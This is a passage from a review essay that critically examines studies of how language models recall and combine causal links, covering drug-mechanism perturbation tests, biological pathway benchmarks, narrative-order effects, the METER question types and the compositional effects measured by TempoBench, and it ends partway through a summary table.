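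The same comparison also suggests that the models have some grasp of causal direction, since very few of the checkable links they wrote were backwards. Models may be better at writing causal links in the right direction than at rejecting backwards ones. This would be a less serious failing than the one Allein and colleagues describe, at least for a reader who only wants the chain.

There are several reasons to treat the 95% with caution. The prompt supplied the first cause and the final effect, which settled the direction of the whole chain before the model began. The same links probably recur across many pairs, so the program probably checked fewer than 545 different links. The program also compared spelling rather than meaning. As Allein and Moens point out, it would miss the match between "heavy rainfall" and "intense precipitation". By their formula, the opposites "increase in rainfall"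 and "decrease in rainfall" score 0.90 for similarity, well above the 0.75 needed for a match.

Some of the counts are puzzling too. The nine models wrote 63,269 links for the X pairs in the first study. In the follow-up, Allein and Moens merged duplicate links within each pair, which should have lowered that number, yet they report 76,812. They may have run the models again or counted differently. They also present one set of results as GPT-4o's, but the counts, 2,900 links for Reddit and 5,606 for X, exactly match DeepSeek R1's in the first study.

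A better test of direction would use links that cannot run backwards, such as a brighter sun warming the Earth. The CausalFlip questions by Wang and colleagues have similarly definite answers. Allein and colleagues started from real arguments, so their material is more realistic, but the right answers to their reversed questions are unknown.

### Models as judges of whole chains

In the fourth check, the models judged their own and one another's complete chains. A chain counted as intact only if the judging model answered yes to every forward link and no to every reversed one. The reasoning models and GPT-4o tended to produce more intact chains than the other models.

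This is a demanding standard, and it becomes more demanding as chains get longer. If a judge affirmed every forward link but also affirmed half of the reversed ones at random, a chain of three links would pass 12.5% of the time and a chain of six links only 1.6% of the time. The two models with the shortest chains on average, o1-mini and o1, therefore had an advantage that had nothing to do with the quality of their links. (The share of individual links that passed did not fall consistently with length.)

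The standard also penalises chains for containing feedback loops. A correct account of how melting ice speeds up warming would fail, because a judge that answered correctly would say yes to some of the reversed links. A model that wrote about one-way processes would therefore do better than an equally accurate model that wrote about feedbacks.

Conversely, questions about single links cannot detect the threshold effects described earlier. Allein and colleagues give the example of cold → narrowed blood vessels → increased blood pressure → stroke → death. Cold weather usually raises blood pressure far too little to cause a stroke.

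The judges may also share mistakes, because the nine models were trained on overlapping text. Several could accept the same false link because it is a common misconception, so agreement between models is weaker evidence than agreement between independent experts would be.

### Ten students as judges

Finally, Allein and colleagues asked ten master's and doctoral students from a communication faculty to judge whether chains were intact and whether they were logically coherent. For each of 18 X pairs, they chose two of o1's chains of about the same length, one that the models had most agreed was intact and one that they had most agreed was broken. The students did not know that a model had written the chains.

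By majority vote, the students judged 27 of the 36 chains intact and 24 coherent. This is a fairly good result for o1, since the researchers had deliberately included chains that other models rejected. It is weaker evidence about the typical model, because the researchers used only the model they considered best. The students also agreed with one another hardly more than chance would predict, so their votes are limited evidence.

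In half of the cases, the students and the models disagreed about whether the chain was intact. The models favoured half of the chains, so a person who accepted every chain without reading it would also have disagreed with them half the time. The models' verdicts were essentially useless for predicting the students' judgements.

Allein and colleagues' description of the study contains a small discrepancy. They report that each chain received four judgements and that each student judged six pairs of chains. Four judgements for each of the 18 pairs would make 72, but ten students judging six pairs each would make only 60. Some chains may have had three judges, or some students may have judged more than six pairs.

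Part of the disagreement comes from the different ways of judging. The students read each chain as a whole, while the models answered separate questions about every link in both directions. One of the chains shows how this could matter:

climate change → ocean acidification → death of shell-forming organisms → disruption of marine food webs → collapse of fish populations → species at risk of extinction

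Nearly all the models rejected this chain, but all four students who judged it found it intact and coherent. The models may have rejected it because some of its links also hold in reverse. For example, a collapse of fish populations would disrupt marine food webs, and a judge that marked this reverse link as true would have to mark the chain as broken.

The chain does contain a different mistake, in its first link. Strictly speaking, climate change does not cause ocean acidification. Carbon dioxide emissions cause both, by warming the planet and by dissolving in seawater. One of the study's own cause-effect pairs links CO2 emissions directly to ocean acidification. None of the four students, who were studying communication and not climate science, objected to that link between climate change and acidification.

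## Whether models fail to recall the links or to combine them

When a model answers a question about a mechanism incorrectly, it may have failed to recall one of the links, or it may have recalled them all but failed to combine them. The difference matters because access to a good database would help with missing links but not with poor reasoning.

Researchers can investigate this by asking a model the same question with and without the mechanism written in the prompt. If the model fails even when given the mechanism, lack of knowledge is not the problem. If it succeeds only when given the mechanism, it can combine links, at least when the prompt supplies them.

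If it isn't given the mechanism, even a model that reasons perfectly can do badly. Suppose it knows 90% of the links in a field, with its gaps scattered at random, and a question depends on four links. The chance that it knows all four is 0.9⁴, or about 66%, so it would have to guess on about a third of such questions.

The two versions of a question also need to be equally hard. *MemoReason* (2026) points out that some earlier studies compared questions about real facts with a separate set about invented ones, so any gap could have come from the questions themselves.

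### Changing one link in a drug's mechanism

Mohan and Karaletsos's *How Well Do LLMs Understand Drug Mechanisms?* applied this design to medicine in November 2025. It used DrugMechDB, a database of curated mechanisms for 4,664 drug-disease pairs. Each mechanism is a graph whose arrows lead from the drug to the disease through intermediates such as proteins and biological processes. Each arrow has a label describing what the link does, such as "decreases activity of".

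The researchers changed one link at a time and asked models what would follow. They presented each change as something doctors had observed in patients taking an experimental drug, since drugs do alter how molecules interact. The changes were chosen at random, so the models were unlikely to have read about them. There were three kinds:

- An added link joins two mechanisms, so that a drug could now treat a disease from the other mechanism.
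- A deleted link stops working, which cuts the drug off from the disease.
- An inverted link does the opposite of what it normally does.

A change is on the surface if the altered link starts at the drug itself, and deep if it starts further along the chain.

The antibiotic ceftriaxone, one of the drugs in the study, can illustrate a deleted link. It acts on PBP2, a protein that bacteria use to build their cell walls. A simplified version of the mechanism is:

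ceftriaxone → (lowers) PBP2 activity → (raises) wall building → (raises) bacterial survival → (raises) infection

Counting "lowers" as −1 and "raises" as +1, the whole chain comes to −1 × 1 × 1 × 1 = −1, so the drug reduces the infection. For a surface deletion, the prompt would state that ceftriaxone no longer affects PBP2 in these patients. For a deep one, it would state that PBP2 no longer affects wall building. In both cases the model has to decide whether ceftriaxone could still treat the infection, and it has four options:

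- No effect: the drug still works.
- Partially blocked: one route is closed, but the drug has others.
- Fully blocked: the drug does not work.
- Contraindicated: the drug could make the disease worse.

The expected answer is "fully blocked" for both deletions, because the graph contains no other route. To get the deep question right from memory, a model has to recall that ceftriaxone works through PBP2 and work out that lowering PBP2 activity no longer has any effect. The surface question is easier to guess because it names the drug in the altered link. A model might answer "fully blocked" just because the drug has lost an effect.

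Control questions help detect such guesses. In these, Mohan and Karaletsos deleted or inverted a link to a random protein that plays no part in the mechanism, so the right answer was "no effect". OpenAI's o3-mini seems to have guessed often. Answering from memory, it got 98.5% of the questions about real surface deletions right but only 39.2% of the controls.

### The effect of supplying the mechanism

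All five models did much better when the prompt included the mechanism. The table gives the share of correct answers across all question types. Stronger models have since replaced all five.

| Model | Version | From memory | Mechanism supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | 0.60 | 0.86 |
| o3-mini | January 2025 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 0.71 | 0.95 |
| o4-mini | April 2025 | 0.76 | 0.97 |
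| Qwen3-4B Thinking | July 2025 | 0.77 | 0.94 |

The next table breaks down o4-mini's results. For added links, the controls are chains that connect the drug to the disease but would not help the patient.

| Change | Real change, from memory | Real change, supplied | Control, from memory | Control, supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added, surface | 0.973 | 0.999 | 0.844 | 0.967 |
| Added, deep | 0.961 | 0.999 | 0.704 | 0.973 |
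| Deleted, surface | 0.955 | 0.999 | 0.898 | 0.992 |
| Deleted, deep | 0.230 | 0.930 | 0.758 | 0.946 |
| Inverted, surface | 0.706 | 0.993 | 0.922 | 0.990 |
| Inverted, deep | 0.306 | 0.888 | 0.900 | 0.957 |

The largest difference is for deep deletions, where o4-mini scored 0.230 from memory and 0.930 with the mechanism supplied. It handled almost all the surface deletions correctly either way. It seems that the model could reason about a drug's mechanism but often could not recall the steps inside it.

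The high scores for added links are less impressive than they look, because a model got credit for any mechanism it produced. When step names were matched approximately, about 28% of the mechanisms that o4-mini wrote from memory for deep additions shared no intermediate step with the reference path.

GPT-4o is the clearest case of a model failing to combine links. On the deep controls for added links, it scored 0.441 from memory and only 0.217 with the mechanisms supplied. Even with every link in the prompt, including one whose effect ran the wrong way, it usually proposed the drug as a treatment. It seems to have detected that a chain existed without working out whether the chain would help. The newer o4-mini largely avoided this failure, scoring 0.973 on the same questions.

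### Real routes that the database omits

Much of o4-mini's low score on deep deletions comes from how the researchers marked its answers. When models answered questions about deep deletions and inversions from memory, they most often said "partially blocked", in 55% of cases. The researchers had marked this answer wrong, but DrugMechDB does not contain every mechanism. In at least one case, the model named another route from the drug to the disease, and the researchers confirmed by searching the web that the route was real.

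The ceftriaxone example has the same problem. Antibiotics of its type act on several related proteins, so a pharmacologist could reasonably answer that losing the route through PBP2 blocks the drug only partially. A model could lose marks for giving that answer if it relies on facts missing from the database. Supplying the mechanism in the prompt fills any gaps in the model's memory, and it also removes this problem by showing which routes the researchers have in mind.

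When Mohan and Karaletsos also accepted "partially blocked", o4-mini's score rose from 0.230 to 0.829 on deep deletions from memory and from 0.306 to 0.781 on deep inversions. This marking is too generous, because the answer was sometimes plainly wrong. In one question, ceftriaxone increased the activity of PBP2 instead of decreasing it, and o4-mini suggested that patients might need a higher dose, which would help the bacteria more. The researchers think the true scores lie between the strict and generous figures.

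Some of the original findings hold even under the generous marking. For deletions, o4-mini still scored lower on deep changes (0.829) than on surface ones (0.978), though the gap was 15 percentage points, compared with 73 under strict marking. For inversions, the gap disappeared, with scores of 0.781 for deep changes and 0.747 for surface ones.

Supplying the mechanism still helped. With the mechanism in the prompt, o4-mini scored 0.930 on deep deletions under strict marking, and more generous marking could only raise that, so the benefit is at least 10 points. The overall scores in the first table appear to be simple averages of the 12 question types, so they can be recalculated. When o4-mini works from memory, accepting "partially blocked" raises its overall score from 0.76 to 0.86. With the mechanism supplied, it scores at least 0.97. Up to about half of the apparent benefit of supplying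 the mechanism therefore came from the marking.

This problem does not affect the controls, and their results suggest that models do make recall errors. On the deep deletion controls, o4-mini's score rose from 0.758 to 0.946 when it could read the mechanism. Without it, models often explained their wrong answers by treating the irrelevant protein as part of the drug's mechanism.

### Knowing each link and still failing

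The drug study cannot show that the remaining errors come from missing links, because the researchers did not ask about each link separately. A model might be able to state that ceftriaxone acts on PBP2 and that PBP2 builds cell walls, yet fail to combine the two facts when neither is in the prompt. Supplying the mechanism would help that model too.

A model can answer two simple questions correctly but fail on a question that combines them. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) credits Press and colleagues (2023) with defining this as the "compositionality gap". For example, a model may know who someone's closest friend is and when that friend was born, but be unable to give the birth date when asked for it in one step. Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, found that this happened even when a model answered 97%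 of the simple questions correctly. Training on text that combined facts about people helped the model answer new questions about those people, but not questions about anyone who had never appeared in such text.

*ImplicitHop* (2026) reports a comparison closer to the drug study. DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron models had to follow chains of facts without writing out any reasoning. When the prompt supplied the facts under invented names, the models followed chains of up to three links at least 94% of the time. When they relied on memory, they followed two-link chains only 37% to 64% of the time, even though they knew every fact involved. Supplying the facts can therefore help a model a lot even when it already knows them all.

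Models fail to combine links less often when they reason in writing. *Composition Collapse* (2026) reports that written reasoning cut these failures by a factor of three to five, after allowing for facts that a model did not reliably know. Four of the five models in the drug study reason before answering, so they probably had less trouble combining links from memory than GPT-4o did.

But reasoning also improves recall. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) attributes most of the gains it measured to models retrieving facts they would otherwise have missed, partly because recalling related facts helped them retrieve the right one. Inventing a false fact while reasoning made the final answer more likely to be wrong. A model reconstructing ceftriaxone's mechanism might recall the role of cell walls only after writing down PBP2. Recalling the links and combining them would then be parts of one process.

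Adding a third kind of question to the drug study, about a single link in the chain, would narrow down the causes of error. If o4-mini answered these questions correctly for every link but failed on the whole chain, missing knowledge could not explain the failure. The single-link questions would need to avoid giving clues to the rest of the mechanism.

### Pathways disturbed by mutations and drugs

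An earlier study, *BioMaze* (Zhao, Ma and colleagues, February 2025), suggested that models recalled the right mechanisms but reasoned badly about them. It includes about 5,100 questions on biological pathways, the networks of molecular interactions that control what cells do. Two language models wrote the questions from more than 6,000 research papers, and experts rejected about 60% of the questions they reviewed. The models tested ranged from the small Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4, and all are now old.

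Some questions concern a normal pathway, such as what one protein does to another in mouse muscle, and others concern a perturbed one, such as what happens when a bacterium lacks a particular gene. The researchers conclude that perturbed pathways are harder, though the difference depended on the prompt. On yes-or-no questions, where guessing gets 50%, GPT-3.5 scored 64.9% on normal pathways and 56.4% on perturbed ones when given two worked examples. Without examples, it scored slightly higher on perturbed pathways (61.5%) than on normal ones (59.9%).

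The gap was clearer on open questions where something else in the system had already changed, such as when a mouse lacks a gene before it receives a drug. The researchers also built PathSeeker, which lets a model search a database of 15,131 links from KEGG, a standard collection of pathways. The table compares the percentages for step-by-step reasoning from memory and for PathSeeker on the open questions.

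| Model | Natural conditions, from memory | Natural conditions, PathSeeker | Already altered, from memory | Already altered, PathSeeker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 67.2 | 66.9 | 43.2 | 57.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.5 | 61.3 | 51.2 | 60.6 |

The database made no real difference under natural conditions but helped considerably with altered systems. This fits the idea that models have memorized typical outcomes and need the individual links only in unusual cases.

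The researchers worked with a doctoral student in biology to sort 200 incorrect answers into four groups by what had gone wrong. Some answers reached no conclusion, some left out a detail that the question required, and some omitted an important step in the pathway. The rest followed the right pathway but drew the wrong conclusion from it, which the researchers call faulty reasoning. Faulty reasoning was the main problem when models worked from memory. With PathSeeker it became much less common, and omitted steps became the main problem, often because the database lacked them or the model did not find them.

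A database supplies facts, so that pattern is odd if the models could already recall the pathway and only reasoned badly. One published example suggests an explanation. EspF, a protein that some gut bacteria inject into human cells, sets off a process that kills the cell. It also binds to a human protein called Abcf2, and the question was how reducing the amount of Abcf2 would affect the killing process. The correct answer is that the process speeds up, because Abcf2 normally holds it back. The model treated Abcf2 as helping EspF and predicted that the process would slow down.

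Zhao and colleagues count this as faulty reasoning, but the model's conclusion followed from its premises, one of which gave a link the wrong sign. The question described Abcf2 as a protein of unknown function, so at least some of what they count as faulty reasoning was missing knowledge.

### Writing out a mechanism from altered molecules

*BIOME-Bench* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, December 2025) gives the model most of the steps in a mechanism but not the links between them. The prompt lists the molecules that changed in an experiment and describes the pathway in general terms, and the model has to explain how the changes are connected.

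One example concerns the cells that break down bone. An experimental compound blocks the protein SGK1, and the chain that the model has to reconstruct is:

SGK1 → STAT3 → MYCL → CTSK → bone breakdown

Each step normally promotes the next, so blocking SGK1 should reduce every later step. The prompt correctly lists MYCL as reduced, but it lists CTSK as promoted. That label seems to describe MYCL's normal effect on CTSK rather than the result of the experiment. It could mislead a model that took it literally.

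The researchers gave ten models 1,347 tasks of this kind, and Qwen3-32B marked the answers out of five. GPT-5.2, then a leading model, averaged 4.58 for causal reasoning and 4.69 for factual accuracy, but only 3.68 for covering the biological outcomes that its explanations should have reached. The high marks should be treated with some caution, because Qwen3-32B also gave 3.17 for causal reasoning to answers in which the researchers had deliberately inserted wrong molecules or links. By a separate measure, GPT-5.2's explanations covered only 37% of the links in the reference graphs.

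A second test isolated single links. The model was given two molecules, their states and the conditions, and had to choose from a fixed list of relations how one molecule affected the other. Accuracy on the 11,578 questions ranged from 42% to 55%, with GPT-5.2 at 54.7% and Gemini 3 Pro at 52.3%.

These scores may understate how many individual links models know, because the answer options overlap. Models often chose "activates", "inhibits" or "leads to" where the reference answer was the vaguer "regulates", and they often confused "leads to" with "activates" or "inhibits". These confusions make up roughly three in ten of all mistakes, assuming that Wei and colleagues counted all ten models. "Activates" may well be true of a link that the reference describes as "regulates", whereas mistaking "activates" for "inhibits" would reverse the effect of the whole chain. A test that scored only the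 direction of each effect would better show whether models know enough to reconstruct mechanisms.

### Newer models and real cell experiments

Two studies from the second half of 2026 tested how well models predict the results of real experiments on cells. In both, giving the models part of the mechanism helped much less than it did in the drug study.

*PertReason* (Kim, Gao and colleagues, July 2026) tests whether models can predict if a drug or genetic change will raise, lower or not change the activity of a given gene in a particular type of cell. Guessing would score 0.333. Without any pathway in the prompt, Qwen3-4B scored 0.343, and its explanations contained 13.5% of the links in the reference paths. When the prompt supplied likely pathways, its explanations contained 84.0% of those links but its score rose only to 0.364, so the model could repeat the mechanism without being able to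 use it to predict the outcome.

That looks like a failure to combine links, but the supplied pathways were imperfect. A program had chosen them without knowing the experiment's result, and some pointed the wrong way. Larger and newer models also struggled. On a smaller set of 1,991 questions, GPT-5.4 scored 0.386 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.437.

Training made far more difference than the prompt did. Kim and colleagues trained a version of Qwen3-4B on the results of similar experiments and explanations of the pathways. It scored 0.677 without a pathway and 0.681 with one, so it had learned to predict the outcomes but gained almost nothing from reading the likely mechanism. It scored 0.792 when given only pathways that agreed with the actual result. Those pathways strongly hint at the answer, so the remaining errors suggest that even the trained model did not always follow the links correctly.

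*CellChain* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models in October, many of them released that year. In one task, the model had to judge whether a cell depends strongly, moderately or hardly at all on a particular gene. Given only the basic question, every model gave the same answer to every question. Adding a description of the gene's molecular role improved accuracy by an average of 3.3 percentage points, and adding its pathways improved it by another 3.8. Adding measurements of how other genes respond when researchers switch the gene off made no clear difference.

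GPT-5.6 Sol benefited more than most, gaining 4.8 points from the molecular description and 13.5 from the pathways. Its final score of 57.5% was the highest of any model. Guessing would score 33.3%, and half of the models scored 35% or less even with all the evidence.

Another task shows how supplied evidence can make a model seem better at reasoning than it is. Models had to identify which of four immune signals researchers had applied to some cells. Notes on the biological processes involved raised accuracy by an average of 42.4 points. But Xia and colleagues had used the signal actually applied to select those notes, so a model could match them to the right option without working out how the signal had affected the cells.

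The drug study's questions were easier because the supplied graph contained enough to answer them. If the only route from a drug to a disease is broken, the drug cannot work. A list of a gene's pathways is not enough to tell whether a cell can live without the gene, because that also depends on how much the cell relies on each pathway and whether another gene can take over. When GPT-5.6 Sol gets such a question wrong, it may still have recalled everything published about the gene and combined it sensibly, since the deciding fact may not be in the prompt or the literature.

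## Whether models follow the chain they are given, and how length and order matter

If a text states every link in a chain and a model still makes a mistake, the cause is something other than missing facts. The order in which the text mentions events may have misled the model, or stored knowledge that conflicts with the text may have done so. The chain may also be too long, or the question may ask for more than the text states.

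### Stories told backwards

Yamin, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Failure Modes of LLMs for Causal Reasoning on Narratives*, tested the effect of order with about 2,500 short stories. Language models wrote each story around a causal chain that was fixed in advance. In one chain, an art exhibition leads to a wine tasting, which leads to a charity fundraiser. Some stories presented the events in causal order and others in reverse, for example from the fundraiser back to the exhibition. The stories were clear enough for people to follow, since researchers who had not seen the chains recovered the right order from 98% of a sample of 100.

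Yamin and colleagues then asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 8B, all from 2024 and long since surpassed, to judge whether one event in a story caused another. GPT-4o did very well on stories told in causal order and clearly worse on reversed ones. Asking it to reason step by step or giving it worked examples made little difference. The gap looks like the result of a position heuristic, and it is better evidence of one than the Llama 2 experiment by Joshi and colleagues, because nobody had trained GPT-4o on artificially uniform text.

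In a further test, the researchers asked GPT-4o to arrange all of a story's events into a causal graph. They then read the answer to each question off the graph, without querying the model again. Accuracy was as high on reversed stories as on the others. But when they gave the model its own graph together with the story and asked it the question, the improvement disappeared, which shows that GPT-4o could work out the chain and still fail to use it.

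Yamin and colleagues suspect that building the graph forces a model to consider the whole story, and that seeing the story again brings back the shortcut. The two tasks also differ. To build the graph, the model only has to put a list of events in order. To say whether the exhibition caused the fundraiser, it also has to decide whether such an indirect contribution counts as causing. This difference can't be the whole explanation, because the model has to make the same decision in stories told in causal order, where GPT-4o did well.

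### Stories that contradict what a model knows

The researchers also wrote stories that contradicted common sense, this time with the events in causal order. In one, a stressful job causes lack of sleep, which makes a woman happier, which improves her thinking. In this story, the job led to her happiness. GPT-4o did poorly on questions like this, apparently because it relied on what it had learned about stress.

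They repeated the test on GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B with links from CauseNet, a large collection of causal claims taken from Wikipedia and other web pages. Some stories used sentences generated by a model, and others joined real sentences from the collection. A pair of events counted as a conflict if the model, asked without the story, answered that it would be unusual for one to cause the other. The table gives the average percentage of correct answers.

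| Sentences | Conflict with stored knowledge | Direct question | Step-by-step reasoning | Extracted graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by a model | No | 99.8 | 99.6 | 99.9 |
| Written by a model | Yes | 67.2 | 73.1 | 98.7 |
| Real | No | 90.9 | 89.2 | 97.9 |
| Real | Yes | 52.1 | 57.6 | 93.2 |

Yamin and colleagues conclude that models fall back on stored knowledge and ignore the story. That is probably true of the woman with the stressful job, since the story states every link and they all concern one person. It is less certain for the CauseNet stories, where one of the conflicting pairs was streambank erosion and higher prices. As the swimming example showed, every link in a chain can be true even if the first event doesn't cause the last, and chains assembled from separate sentences are especially prone to this. The researchers selected pairs that the model found implausible, so they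 may have included many chains whose ends are not really connected. A model that answered "no" to one of these would be marked wrong for a sensible judgement.

The extracted graph doesn't allow for that judgement, because once the events are in a line, every earlier event counts as a cause of every later one. So its 93.2% partly measures agreement with the assumption that causation always carries through to the end of a chain. The researchers did have a model check that neighbouring sentences followed logically, which should have removed the worst cases. Scoring only neighbouring events would settle the matter, because the text states those links outright and a "no" would mean the model had failed to follow it.

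### One text, three kinds of question

*METER* (Li, Huang and colleagues, April 2026) kept the text the same and varied the question. It contains 4,145 short passages, each with three five-option multiple-choice questions. The first asks what caused something (discovery), the second what a new action would do (intervention), and the third what would have happened if the past had been different (counterfactual).

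One passage describes a patient with a blocked artery. The blockage starved the heart muscle of blood, and more of the muscle died during the four hours the blockage went untreated. The discovery question is what starved the muscle. The intervention question is what to expect if doctors perform a procedure that, according to the passage, reopens blocked vessels. The counterfactual question is whether less muscle would have died if the first examination had found the blockage.

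Li and colleagues tried to prevent models from answering from memory. They kept a cause-and-effect pair only if three strong models, shown the pair without the passage, all agreed that it had no inherent causal link. Gemini 2.5 Pro then wrote the questions and answers, and people edited them and removed the bad ones. The table gives the percentage of questions that people and some of the models answered correctly. The models were given no worked examples.

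| | Discovery | Intervention | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (2025) | 87.03 | 53.47 | 43.26 |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 87.92 | 77.96 | 67.42 |
| GPT-5 (2025) | 92.96 | 82.17 | 72.14 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (2025) | 93.50 | 81.92 | 73.05 |
| People | 95.80 | 92.80 | 91.00 |

Averaged over every model and prompt, accuracy was 85.12% on discovery, 69.34% on intervention and 58.85% on counterfactuals. The study reports the drops from discovery as 15.78% and 26.27%, but these are percentage points. Relative to the discovery score, accuracy fell by 19% on intervention and 31% on counterfactuals.

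Those averages understate how well current models do, because almost half of the results come from five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. Gemini 3 Pro, given worked examples, lost 8.59 points on intervention and 15.79 on counterfactuals. People still lost less, 3.0 and 4.8 points respectively.

Li and colleagues found that on discovery questions, the most common mistake was to choose a fact that was true but irrelevant. Asked what caused a car crash, for example, a model might answer that the car was on Main Street, even though the passage gives the brakes as the cause. Such answers made up 46% of Gemini 3 Flash's errors and 55% of Qwen3-4B's. On the other two kinds of question, models more often chose options that the passage did not support or that contradicted it. In the heart example, a model would make this mistake by answering that the procedure cuts deaths by half, since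 the passage gives no such figure.

Gemini 3 Flash made more errors of both kinds on counterfactuals than on discovery questions. It chose an irrelevant fact about 230 times, up from about 190, and made unsupported claims about 705 times, up from about 120. Irrelevant facts therefore accounted for a smaller percentage of its errors, even though it chose them more often.

When the researchers added the relevant parts of the passage to the prompt as a separate item, accuracy improved by 3 points on discovery, 2.5 on intervention and 4.6 on counterfactuals. Most of the difficulty therefore seems to lie in working out what follows from those parts when something changes, rather than in finding them.

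METER also helps to interpret the CauseNet results. GPT-4o answered 88% of the discovery questions correctly, even though models found no link between those events without the passage. It could evidently identify an unfamiliar link when the text stated it and the question asked about it directly. In the earlier study, GPT-4o had more trouble when a link contradicted its prior knowledge or when the question was about events several steps apart.

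### Why length could matter

The earlier calculation about gaps in a model's knowledge also applies to mistakes in following a chain. If a model gets each link right 90% of the time and its mistakes are independent, it gets a whole five-link chain right 0.9⁵, or 59%, of the time. The table gives the figures for other chain lengths and per-link accuracies.

| Accuracy on each link | 2 links | 5 links | 10 links | 20 links |
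|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 64% | 33% | 11% | 1% |
| 90% | 81% | 59% | 35% | 12% |
| 99% | 98% | 95% | 90% | 82% |

A small improvement in a model's accuracy on single links greatly improves its accuracy on long chains. So two studies can use chains of the same length and reach opposite conclusions about whether length matters, just because one tested a better model.

Endpoint accuracy would fall more slowly than the table suggests, because mistakes can cancel out. Suppose a chain has five links, each of which raises or lowers the next variable, and the model reverses each link 10% of the time. If it reverses two links, its prediction for the final effect is still correct. It would get the final direction right 66% of the time, but the whole path right only 59% of the time.

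Real mistakes are also unlikely to be independent. A model that misunderstands a subject will probably get several links wrong in the same chain, which leaves more of the other chains completely correct. The calculation is therefore a baseline rather than a forecast. A model that scores below it probably has trouble combining links, as well as getting individual ones wrong.

### How effects combine along a path

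A model can put every link of a causal chain in the right place and still misjudge how strongly the first cause affects the last effect. *Compositional Causal Reasoning Evaluation in Language Models* (Maasch, Hüyük and colleagues, 2025) presents a test for this. Its simplest illustration is not causal. If going from X to Y costs 1.5 and going from Y to Z costs 2.0, going from X to Z through Y costs 3.5. A model should answer 3.5 both when asked for the cost of the whole route and when asked for the sum of its two parts.

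Causal effects along a chain of this kind multiply instead of adding up. Suppose that heavy rain raises the chance of a flooded road from 0.1 to 0.9, an effect of 0.8. A flooded road raises the chance that the bus is late from 0.2 to 0.7, an effect of 0.5. If rain delays the bus in no other way, the chance of a late bus is:

With rain: 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.65

Without rain: 0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.25

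The total effect of rain on the bus is the difference, 0.40, which is also 0.8 × 0.5.

Maasch and colleagues prove that the same rule holds for the probability of necessity and sufficiency (PNS), which is the probability that the effect would happen with the cause but not without it. The proof assumes that the cause never prevents the effect and that no hidden factor influences both. It also covers branching graphs if every route from the cause to the effect passes through some shared variable. Everything on one side of that variable can then be treated as a single link.

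The rule allows two checks on a model. One compares its answers with the true values, and the other compares its answers with each other. In the bus example, a model might make these estimates:

| Effect of rain on flooding | Effect of flooding on the bus | Product | Model's estimate of the total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.40 | Correct and consistent |
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.54 | 0.54 | Consistent but wrong |
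| 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.60 | Links correct, total wrong and inconsistent |

The second row shows that consistent answers can be false. The third describes a model that gets the links right but doesn't use them to work out the total, much as GPT-4o failed to use its own graph.

The researchers tested seven models from the Llama, Phi and GPT families on a maths word problem. Errors increased with the complexity of the causal path for every model except OpenAI's o1. Small mistakes would be enough to cause this increase. If a model overestimates each of five effects by 10% and multiplies them, its answer will be 61% too high.

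The most likely reason for the exception is that OpenAI trained o1 to reason at length before answering, which lets it work out each part and check the result. o1 was still the only exception when Maasch and colleagues prompted the models to reason step by step, so the training probably matters more than the instruction. But o1 differed from the others in other ways too, and one word problem isn't enough to tell which difference was responsible.

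### Causes computed from a machine

In most tests of causal reasoning, people or language models decide the right answers. In *Mechanics of Learned Reasoning 1*, Holzer, Fishell and colleagues (2025) avoided this with TempoBench, a test in which a program computes the true causes. Its questions are about automata, simple machines that move between states according to fixed rules. An automaton might control, for example, which of several programs can use a shared resource. The prompt gives the model all the rules and a record of what the machine did. The model has to work out which earlier inputs were necessary for a particular output.

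A set of inputs counts as the cause if it meets three conditions: the inputs and the output both occurred, changing those inputs could have prevented the output, and no smaller set of inputs meets the first two conditions. The last condition matters because a rule may mention more than was necessary. Suppose one rule opens a door for a valid card during the day, and another opens it for a valid card at night. If the door opens at noon, the rule that opened it mentions both the card and the time of day, but only the card was necessary.

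The first version of the study, from October 2025, tested five models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. A model got credit for a time step only if it named exactly the right inputs. The combined F1 score was 65.6% on normal problems and 7.5% on hard ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, with 61.5% and 12.5%, ahead of the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5, with 56.7% and 3.6%. (The combined score on normal problems is higher than any single model's, so the researchers must have calculated the two in different ways.)

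On a separate task, the models had to follow the machine forwards and check what it did at each step. They scored 52.8% on normal problems and 61.0% on hard ones, so they were not simply confused by the format. When they had to work backwards to the causes, they scored far lower than this on hard problems but higher on normal ones.

The fall from 65.6% to 7.5% does not isolate the effect of length, because Holzer and colleagues chose the hard problems for high values on five features at once. These were how late the output occurred and the numbers of states, rules, causal inputs and distinct inputs. Scores were lower on problems with more states and rules, but higher on those with more causal inputs. The researchers' explanation is that when there are more causal inputs, a model has less need to connect events far apart in time. A longer causal history can therefore be easier to trace if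 it has no large gaps.

A 2026 revision of the study offers a better comparison. It classifies a problem as hard based only on whether the record has more than six steps. The table gives the average percentage of steps that models got exactly right, excluding steps at which no input was necessary.

| Model | All records | Long records only |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 (May 2025) | 29.8 | 23.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2, without reasoning | 24.4 | 19.9 |
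| DeepSeek V3.2, with reasoning | 22.3 | 21.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 24.4 | 20.9 |

If half of the records were long, as the design implies, these models scored about 1 to 12 points higher on short records than on long ones, but they did badly on both.

Their main error was naming too many inputs. Without reasoning, DeepSeek V3.2 copied out the rule's entire condition on 73.9% of these steps, which in the door example would mean answering "the card and the time of day". When the researchers hid three-quarters of the rules, DeepSeek's accuracy at following the machine forwards fell from 79.5% to 31.8%, but its accuracy on causes only from 24.4% to 21.0%. They conclude that the model had not been using the rules to work out what was necessary. Its score on causes had little room to fall, but the copying supports their conclusion.

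### Why the studies disagree about length

The studies give different answers on whether longer chains are harder.

| Study | What grew | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yamin and colleagues, causal order | Number of events | Accuracy stayed high |
| Yamin and colleagues, reverse order | Number of events | Accuracy fell substantially |
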